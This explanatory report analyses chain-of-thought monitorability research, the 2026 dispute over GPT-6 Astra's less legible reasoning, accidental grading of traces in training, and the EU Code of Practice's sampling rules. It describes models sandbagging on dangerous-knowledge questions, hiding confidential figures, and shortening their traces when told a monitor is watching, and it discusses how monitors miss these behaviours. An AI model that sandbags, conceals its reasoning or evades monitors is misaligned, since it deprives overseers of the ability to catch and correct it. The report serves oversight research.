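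According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, models' scores for following instructions about their reasoning traces ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. When the instructions applied to the final output instead, the same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted its mistake in the trace and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by up to four percentage points.

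OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives 15.4% as the highest controllability score for any current frontier model. OpenAI presumably did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about a year old, as current. OpenAI now reports controllability in its system cards. According to The Decoder, the first reported figure was 0.3%, for GPT-5.4 Thinking at a trace length of 10,000 characters.

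A low score is reassuring if following a harmless instruction takes the same skill as hiding a bad intention. The researchers argue that avoiding one word is easier than secretly pursuing a complicated side task, so a model that fails at the first is unlikely to manage the second. This is plausible, but a model could also slant its reasoning towards a respectable excuse without following any rule about particular words. The researchers expect that to be even harder, but acknowledge that someone should test this.

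Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' own post explains how they obtained the closed models' raw traces. Four of the researchers also signed OpenAI's announcement, so the company could presumably supply the traces of its own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.7% on traces and 61.9% on outputs, but the source of its traces is less clear because Anthropic stopped displaying full reasoning at some point after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the researchers had only summaries of some traces, the scores would partly reflect the summariser's writing. For instance, a model that reasoned in capitals as instructed could be marked as failing because the summariser used normal capitalisation.

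Anyone can download CoT-Control and repeat the test on DeepSeek R1, but outsiders can't repeat it on GPT-5.4 Thinking. For that model, they have to trust the 0.3% score reported by OpenAI, which helped design the test and benefits from a low score.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with its competitors' models. Its monitorability study included three outside models whose full traces it could read. Only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was closed, and the DeepSeek model had just eight billion parameters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how OpenAI's models compared with the best that Anthropic or Google had at the time.

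### When a result carries over

A result on an open-weight model should carry over to a closed one if the two models share whatever produced it. Usually nobody knows what that is, and developers of closed models publish little about the models' size or training. The available evidence suggests that differences in training are a bigger obstacle to carrying results over than differences in size.

OpenAI reports that larger models in two open-weight families were somewhat more controllable, though the effect tapered off. Young tested 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found that model family and training method were better predictors than size of whether models acknowledged hints. Han and colleagues also found that faithfulness did not reliably improve with size. These findings do not rule out a change at some larger scale, but small size alone does not make a model a poor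 stand-in for a closed one.

Length matters more, at least for some properties. Models became less controllable as they reasoned for longer, so a test with short traces could make a closed model seem better at disguising its reasoning than it is on hard problems. In *Leaky Thoughts*, personal data became more common as traces grew, so short traces could understate how much of it a closed model's reasoning contains. The unconstrained traces in the experiment on length averaged 350 tokens, while closed models can write tens of thousands. The trend may continue that far, or it may flatten once a model has mentioned everything it knows about the user.

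Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested successive versions of a small OLMo model during reinforcement learning and found that its controllability fell more than tenfold. They suspect that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high because Anthropic had applied training pressure to its traces, and that later Claude models scored lower because Anthropic stopped doing so and gave them more reinforcement learning. Only Anthropic can check this explanation, but if they are right, the same company's models can differ greatly because of a decision that outsiders cannot see.

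The clearest evidence on whether findings from open models apply to closed ones comes from tests that treat both alike, two of which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, both models left most of the hints they had used out of their reasoning traces, so DeepSeek-R1 was a tolerable guide to Claude. In the test of controllability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were at opposite ends of the range, at 36.1% and 0.1%, so using one to predict the other would have been badly misleading. Nothing about either model would have let a researcher predict this difference between the two tests.

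*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether the answers of 16 open and closed models depend on each step of their written reasoning. In a group of general-purpose models that included the closed GPT-5.4 and the open DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's closed o4-mini, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which would mean that open and closed models with similar training behave similarly.

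The evidence for this is shaky, though it would be convenient for academic researchers if true. The paper puts GPT-OSS in the general-purpose group, although OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. Outsiders also can't get o4-mini's raw trace from the API, so the steps studied were probably ones the model wrote in its visible answer. Han and colleagues found the opposite tendency within families of open models, where adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning could make reasoning less faithful. The two studies define faithfulness differently, so both may be right.

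If a general pattern appears in several open model families and in the few closed models tested, such as models' weakness at controlling their reasoning traces, it seems reasonable to expect it in other closed models. Specific rates can't be extrapolated this way, and a problem's absence from open models doesn't show that closed models lack it. A researcher who had tested only open models in early 2026 could have predicted that most closed models would score low on controllability, but would have had no reason to expect 36.1% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An auditor judging a particular model needs to know whether it is such an exception.

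### What open models offer that traces do not

Researchers might still prefer open models even if every company published its traces. A trace is only the text that a model wrote, but with the parameters, researchers can also examine the calculations behind it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* does this in a simple way, by reading off the probability of each possible first word in a trace. Even when the instructions called for a different opening, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B gave "Okay" a probability of more than 98%. The instructions made permitted openings more likely, but never likely enough to appear often. Researchers with only the traces would have seen that the models disobeyed, but not that the instructions had any effect. Other researchers look inside the network for information that the trace leaves out about whether an answer is correct, which is one way to detect an unfaithful trace.

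The developers of OLMo publish its training data and code as well as its parameters. Researchers can use intermediate versions of a model to track how a property changes during training, as Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues did for controllability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the monitorability of two models in the same way. Doing this for a closed model would require access to versions that the company never released.

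Researchers can also study designs that the leading companies may adopt later. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that run through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before they write anything. The researchers had complete traces because all the models were open. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies OpenAI's published monitorability tests to a model that refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly one by one. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, but it never misbehaved on the one published test that depends on misbehaviour, so the researchers had no examples for a monitor to catch. Studies of open models can miss a problem that worries people about closed ones because the open models behave too well or aren't capable enough to show it.

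Perhaps the most important advantage is that other researchers can repeat the work, because even careful studies contain mistakes. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected one in OpenAI's own intervention evaluations. The company had kept every question on which the behaviour was even slightly more frequent with the intervention than without it. Even if an intervention has no effect, the behaviour will be more frequent on many questions by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an influence that doesn't exist.

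The new method compares 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without. It uses 60% of each set to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible and calculates the score from the rest, so the same chance fluctuation cannot both qualify a question for inclusion and inflate its score. OpenAI had earlier seen the monitorability of sandbagging fall late in a training run, but this was an artefact of the old method. After the correction, too few questions remained from about step 600 onwards to report any score. OpenAI found this error in measurements of its own closed model, and nobody outside the company had the runs. Young released the prompts, outputs and judgements from his study of open models, so outsiders can check them for errors.

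Researchers do not always get the full benefit of open weights. The largest models need expensive hardware, so academics often use them through someone else's API. Young used all 12 of his models this way, so an update to DeepSeek-R1 may have affected his result for it. He also lists the size of ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate in his study, as undisclosed. This is odd for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the parameters can count them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* leaves GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, out of its analysis of probabilities because the API did not return them for reasoning tokens. The researchers could read GLM-5.2's traces, but for this analysis they had no more access than they would have had to a closed model that displayed its reasoning.

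## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning

In September 2026 an argument broke out over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which seemed to do less of its reasoning in writing than earlier models. Studies of open-weight models could not settle the argument because it concerned one closed model. OpenAI had the traces, the architecture and the training records, while its critics had only a press report, the test results OpenAI published and whatever they could learn by using the product.

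People on both sides had already agreed on what developers should do. About forty researchers signed the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

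OpenAI followed most of the paper's requests about publication. The weight it gave monitorability in its decisions is much less clear. It released Astra despite the decline and promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not name the limit.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the seven most important things to know about Astra's launch on 3 September. The measurements are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which mainly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As in its 2025 study, OpenAI gave its monitors the traces, the actions or both. It scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of other runs it correctly passed. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and passes 80% of other runs scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores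 zero.

When nothing encouraged the models to evade monitoring, monitors that read only traces did worse on Astra than on Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but in two it did not. One of those two used health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed independent of the opinion. The small open models that Bürger and colleagues studied similarly left out the influence of a patient's sex.

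Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but the transcripts make this result less reassuring. In one test, both models hid the same confidential figures in a document. Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra usually used conspicuous encoded comments. Astra scored better because its figures were easier to spot, and OpenAI found no sign that it had intended to hide them any less. In another test, Sol lost points because some of its innocent traces looked suspicious to the monitor. OpenAI could correct these impressions because it had the transcripts, but outsiders who received only the scores could not have noticed either problem.

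The changes were larger when OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave the models instructions about their traces or stopped them from writing any.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about the trace, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that obeyed such an instruction, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
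| Sandbagged questions caught by a trace-only monitor after an instruction to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Length of mathematical problem solved half the time without written reasoning, AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first row uses the CoT-Control tasks, on which most models had scored poorly in the spring. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% at the same trace length. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol reasoned about the question anyway, while Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly.

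In the sandbagging test, OpenAI asked both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which reads the whole run, caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. OpenAI wrote that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Seeing more of a model's actions doesn't help much here, because the action is just a wrong answer.

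OpenAI also instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. The trace-only monitor caught every successful attack when nobody mentioned monitoring. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote much less in its trace, some successful attacks had no trace, and the trace-only monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

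When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematical problem while writing software, a monitor with the full transcript always detected this. The problems required long reasoning, normally taking Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text, so the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

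*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, objects that a trace can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. A conspirator who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times. The monitor in OpenAI's test was also looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and mathematics is unusually hard to do without writing it down. The result is good evidence against a general ability to reason in code, but weaker evidence that every plan complicated enough to need written reasoning would be visible in the trace.

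### The report of looped layers

The public argument began just before the launch, when The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. Kahn (2026) explains the technique in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*. An ordinary model sends each token through its layers once, while a looped model, like the open ones mentioned earlier, repeats one block of layers before it writes anything. The results passed from one loop to the next are numbers that people cannot read.

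Take a model with L layers that runs a block of m of them r times. The number of layers a token passes through is

D = L + (r − 1)m

An ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. If a looped model runs 50 of its 100 layers three times, its depth is 200, so it can carry out twice as many successive steps between written tokens. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, which gives companies a strong reason to use them. Reasoning that never becomes text is also harder for a competitor to distil.

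Greenblatt called the reported design possibly the worst single development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the amount of unwritten reasoning in Astra seemed limited, but he worried mainly that OpenAI or a competitor would increase it until models hardly needed written reasoning. He had recently worked on an outside investigation that relied heavily on the reasoning traces of OpenAI agents. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) and TNW also quote him as writing that Astra "looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head".

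Pachocki replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was becoming less reliable, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible.

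This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the report "very bad if true" but now called the small increase in depth great news. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4, but worried about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to set up an industry standard, because other companies might go further.

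Pachocki's statement was more specific than anything in the press, and it rules out the worst interpretation, that Astra does the equivalent of dozens of forward passes before each word. But outsiders cannot convert it into a number of layers, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't explain why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, the increase in depth from Sol to Astra could be more than twofold.

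### What would separate the explanations

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki attributed the decline in monitorability to several factors. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, lets them do more without writing anything down.

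Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, worked at AISI when it appeared and now works at OpenAI. He wrote that the company attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to direct training pressure on traces or changes in architecture. His evidence was that controllability and the ability to work without a trace had risen together over a few generations of models. That is little data, and some other change in training could have caused both to rise.

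*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for capability to explain all of it. Based on Astra's general ability, it estimates that the model should have managed problems of about five to nine minutes without written reasoning, but Astra managed 30.9. It also notes that reinforcement learning previously made models less controllable, as Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues found with OLMo, whereas Korbak reported that Astra became more controllable during that stage.

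Each explanation predicts something different about what a tester would find.

| Explanation | Performance without a trace | Trace length | Text of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Rises in line with earlier models' progress | Falls wherever the task has become easier | Ordinary, with steps missing |
| Looped layers | Rises more than pretraining predicts and falls if the developer removes loops | Falls wherever the task has become easier | Ordinary, with steps missing |
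| Learned concealment | Need not change | Falls most where the content would be incriminating | Excuses, euphemisms or private codes |

Astra's performance without a trace improved more than eightfold in AISI's test, which is strong evidence that it simply needs to write less. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Another group tested Astra on a wider set of tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* and estimated its time horizon without a trace at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is rough because the tasks were nearly too easy for Astra. Still, the group's median forecast, using data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

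Better pretraining and looped layers could each explain a jump of this size. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test Astra with fewer loops or train a similar model without looped layers, and only OpenAI can do that. The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident architectural changes did not cause the decline. Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture later.

Trace length gives some evidence of concealment. In the decoy test, the traces became shorter when only a sentence about monitoring was changed. Neither pretraining nor loops can explain that effect by themselves, although they may have allowed Astra to manage without a trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* also describes the general decline in trace length as concentrated in environments where the model has something to hide. OpenAI's comparison of traces of equal length supports this only in part, since the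 gap in two of the relevant environments mostly disappeared at longer lengths.

Outsiders could do some of this themselves. Since the API reports the number of reasoning tokens, a researcher could send Astra the same task with and without a sentence about monitoring and compare the counts. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI does not offer the public a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off. But in the image study mentioned earlier, Astra hardly ever reasoned at the lowest setting, and a researcher could discard the few runs in which it did. These comparisons would not show whether a long trace was honest, and the public version refuses the kind of advanced cyberattack used in the decoy test.

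The text itself is out of their reach. One way to test it is to have a separate language model read the traces and record how well it predicts each token. If it gives the token xᵢ a probability pᵢ after reading everything before it, the average surprise over N tokens is

H = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The perplexity is e to the power H. A perplexity of 4 means the reader's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. If Astra's traces had a much higher perplexity than Sol's on the same problems, that would suggest compressed or private language. A low value would be less informative, because a carefully disguised code or a respectable-sounding excuse could read like ordinary prose. People would still have to read the traces and use the rewording test to check for hidden codes.

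AISI read some of Astra's raw reasoning and found it more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. The text was generally understandable but had more phrases whose meaning was unclear, some of which would probably make sense to a reader with more context. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the text became less legible in later turns of long tasks. It had little time, could not complete tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Reasoning summaries could not replace the raw text, because up to 80% of them were missing from what the API returned on long simulated cyberattacks.

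### The perplexity figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models, a different measurement from the similar-sounding one just described. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki reports how well OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict internal company code they have not seen. The figures do not measure how predictable or readable a reasoning trace is.

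OpenAI's perplexity figures do bear on Pachocki's claim that better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. The figures are logarithms of perplexity, which correspond to H above, and lower values are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms per token, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1.

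In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the published graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026, in a footnote, mainly to long-term research and investment in computing.

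The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, since pretraining improved in the same year that Astra became able to do so much without a trace. But the looped layers could still be the cause, because a better architecture should also lower perplexity. A stronger test would plot each model's performance without a trace against its perplexity. If Pachocki is right, pretraining should have improved that performance slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and much faster afterwards, and Astra should lie near the same curve as its predecessors. If Astra lay far above the curve, something other than pretraining would have to explain the difference.

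Outsiders cannot check the figures without the private code and the probabilities that each base model gave to every token of it. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen data. Thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it. Thezvi also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that no comparable values are available from other laboratories. Perplexity also does not capture much of what reasoning models can do, because written reasoning raises a model's capability without lowering its perplexity.

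OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing the figures, so it is less likely to have published them only to win this argument. Pachocki's purpose was to propose that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures. Companies would not exceed these limits until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to trace monitoring. He expects current auditing methods to deteriorate further.

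### Traces graded by accident

Only one explanation, training pressure on traces, had a documented precedent at OpenAI. In spring 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally let some graders read the reasoning traces of models in training. The graders, language models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, should have received only the output. OpenAI discovered the mistake after building a system to detect such access automatically and searching its earlier training runs.

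OpenAI showed outsiders a draft of its analysis before publishing it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, to which Greenblatt contributed, describes OpenAI's finding that the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing traces in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

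OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm, and gave two main reasons:

- Graders that could read the trace gave much the same scores as graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without the trace whose instructions differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

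OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. In all but one, it graded more samples than it had when training any of the released models. The properties it measured did not change substantially.

Redwood mostly agreed. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for these tests to detect. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and that the grader penalized only those traces. That would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 attempts per million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The grader's average scores would hardly change and the monitorability score might not change at all, but the model could learn to stop mentioning its wish. Redwood put the chance that the training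 had taught the models to suppress signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

Whether so few examples could teach a model anything depends on how much training it had in total. Redwood guessed that the total was ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader covered 1.5% of them and reading the trace changed its score 1% of the time, the model would have trained on 1.5 billion tokens whose scores were affected by the trace. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out a 1% effect, because graders with slightly different instructions might well disagree 3% of the time. OpenAI knew the true amount of training but withheld it as commercially sensitive. Its staff also told Redwood that they considered the scenario about a wish for power unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

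After Redwood's outside review, OpenAI revised the post to address Redwood's most important criticisms and added answers to its main questions. But Redwood assessed OpenAI's argument using what OpenAI wrote and told it, and did not examine the traces. Redwood states that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence.

The new detector makes it more plausible that nobody graded Astra's traces directly, but it would presumably miss indirect pressure on them. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from GPT-5.4 to its successors. Training on outputs alone can also change how a model writes its traces. Redwood thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accidental grading did. An outsider would need training records and intermediate versions of the models to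 look for these effects. According to thezvi, OpenAI agreed in November to show some of these materials to four outside assessors.

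## The EU Code of Practice and its five samples per evaluation

Redwood had to judge OpenAI's account of the accidental grading from what the company chose to share, but in the European Union a regulator can ask for more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with biological or cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties.

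The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Of the seven providers compared earlier, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but both show raw traces anyway. Meta is not on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way.

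Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model and its training, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and gives all evaluation results relevant to them. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report need not contain any samples from the evaluations, so the AI Office may not receive them until three weeks after the model's release.

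### The rule and the meaning of "outputs"

The full report must contain "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". Samwald and colleagues give completions, generations and trajectories (records of the steps an AI agent takes in one run) as examples. Five is the minimum, though TNW gives the number as simply five. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples, and the company must also supply any particular trajectories that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

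The Code does not specify who should draw the samples or how. A company could keep drawing until it got five harmless ones, and the AI Office would struggle to notice. The Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the samples itself.

It is also unclear whether a company has to include the raw reasoning trace, because the Code's glossary does not define "outputs".

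The Code's wording elsewhere supports a narrow reading of "outputs" that excludes reasoning, because it uses "chains-of-thought" to refer to reasoning. The rule on evaluators' access lists chains-of-thought separately from "raw model outputs". Of the Code's examples of monitoring after release, one covers a model's inputs and outputs and another covers hidden chains-of-thought. TNW seems to adopt the narrow reading too, since it describes inputs and outputs as what remains when reasoning is no longer in text.

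The Code's examples include trajectories, which supports a broad reading because the record of an agent's run often includes its reasoning. The Code also requires its rules to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A sample of wrong answers from a test of dangerous knowledge is almost useless for that purpose if nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging.

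The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a company that sent only final answers could cite the rule's wording in its defense. It could also send reasoning summaries, which the rule neither mentions nor forbids. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application of the Code consistent, so it could settle the question there without rewriting the Code.

### Who gets access to more

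The Code gives the people who test a model more access than it gives those who read the report. It entitles evaluation teams to adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to the model's chains-of-thought, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so commercial inconvenience alone should not justify a refusal. Teams should have at least 20 business days to evaluate most risks.

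These terms apply to a company's own staff and to independent external evaluators, whom signatories normally have to involve before release. A company does not need external evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The AI Office is still working out with experts how independent and qualified these evaluators must be.

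After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chains-of-thought, "if available". This could mean "if the model writes any" or "if the company makes them available". The first reading is more plausible, because the same measure mentions hidden chains-of-thought as something for companies to monitor, and because the entitlement would mean very little under the second.

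Evaluators also get some protection. The company must not train its models on their tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against them if they follow certain rules. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. An evaluator with this status would have been much safer than the o1 users who received OpenAI's warnings. However, companies choose the evaluators using criteria they write themselves.

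The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, and must respect the Act's confidentiality rules. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not include any samples. The five-sample rule therefore doesn't directly give samples to academics who want to check an evaluation.

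The AI Office can learn more about GPT-6 Astra than the critics in September could, because signatories must keep a detailed description of a model's architecture and provide it on request. The Code also gives a less legible chain-of-thought as an example of a change that the Model Report might need to mention. With the architecture and the raw traces, the Office could start to examine OpenAI's explanation for the decline in monitorability, but it would not have a version of Astra without looped layers for comparison.

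### What five samples can show

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of the runs in an evaluation. The formula used earlier for a student model's repeated attempts also gives the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent random runs:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of the runs shows it.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 30 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
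|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Five samples will usually miss even fairly common misconduct. OpenAI's monitor flagged deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's responses. At that rate, five random responses would include a flagged response only about 10% of the time.

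If none of the samples shows the behaviour, the reader can calculate how common it might still be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five clean runs, the bound is about 45%. A model that cheats in 40% of runs would still produce five clean runs about 8% of the time. Thirty clean runs lower the bound to about 9.5%, and 3,000 lower it to about 0.1%. For large samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

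A single bad run among the five proves that the behaviour occurs, but its frequency remains very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. The AI Office would have good reason to request more samples, which the Code allows.

A Model Report covers many evaluations, which makes a behaviour easier to find if it is spread across them. With 40 evaluations, the Office would have at least 200 samples. If a model showed signs of recognising the test in 1% of runs in every evaluation, the chance of finding at least one case would be about 87%. But if it sandbagged in 10% of runs in one biology test and nowhere else, the other 195 samples would contain no cases and the chance would still be 41%.

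All of these figures assume that the reader recognises the behaviour whenever a sample contains it. If the reader recognises it only with probability d, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

This makes the meaning of "outputs" important. For sandbagging, d is close to zero if the sample contains only a wrong answer, and collecting more samples hardly helps. Even the trace may not be enough, since OpenAI's trace-only monitor caught under 11% of sandbagged questions after OpenAI told Astra to evade it. If Astra sandbagged in 10% of runs and a reader did no better than that monitor, the reader would detect sandbagging in a set of five samples about 5% of the time.

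### When the figures do not apply

The formulas also assume that chance alone decides which runs the reader gets. Suppose that a run with the behaviour has probability a of entering the sample and a run without it has probability b. The expected share of bad runs in the sample is then roughly

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

which equals p only if a and b are equal. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs and a search is 100 times as likely to pick those runs, about half of the sample will show it. Selection can also work the other way without any dishonesty. A company might discard runs that crashed or ended early, and cheating might be more common in exactly those runs.

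A reader who doesn't know a and b cannot calculate p from the sample, however large it is. This applies to the particular trajectories that companies must add to the five random samples, so the report should label those trajectories separately. It also applies to the transcripts OpenAI shared after the Hugging Face incident.

The five samples may also not be independent. Evaluators often let a model attempt each task several times, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If a company picks one task at random and sends five attempts at it, and the model always behaves the same way on that task, the five samples give no more information than one. The chance of seeing a behaviour that affects 10% of tasks then falls from 41% to 10%, and the upper bound on the behaviour's frequency when no sample shows it rises from 45% to 95%.

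In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate an effective sample size. For n runs in groups of m, with correlation ρ between runs in the same group, it is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty runs in six groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, give about as much information as ten independent runs. If none of the runs shows the behavior being tested for, the upper bound on its rate is then about 26%, instead of the 9.5% that thirty independent runs would give.

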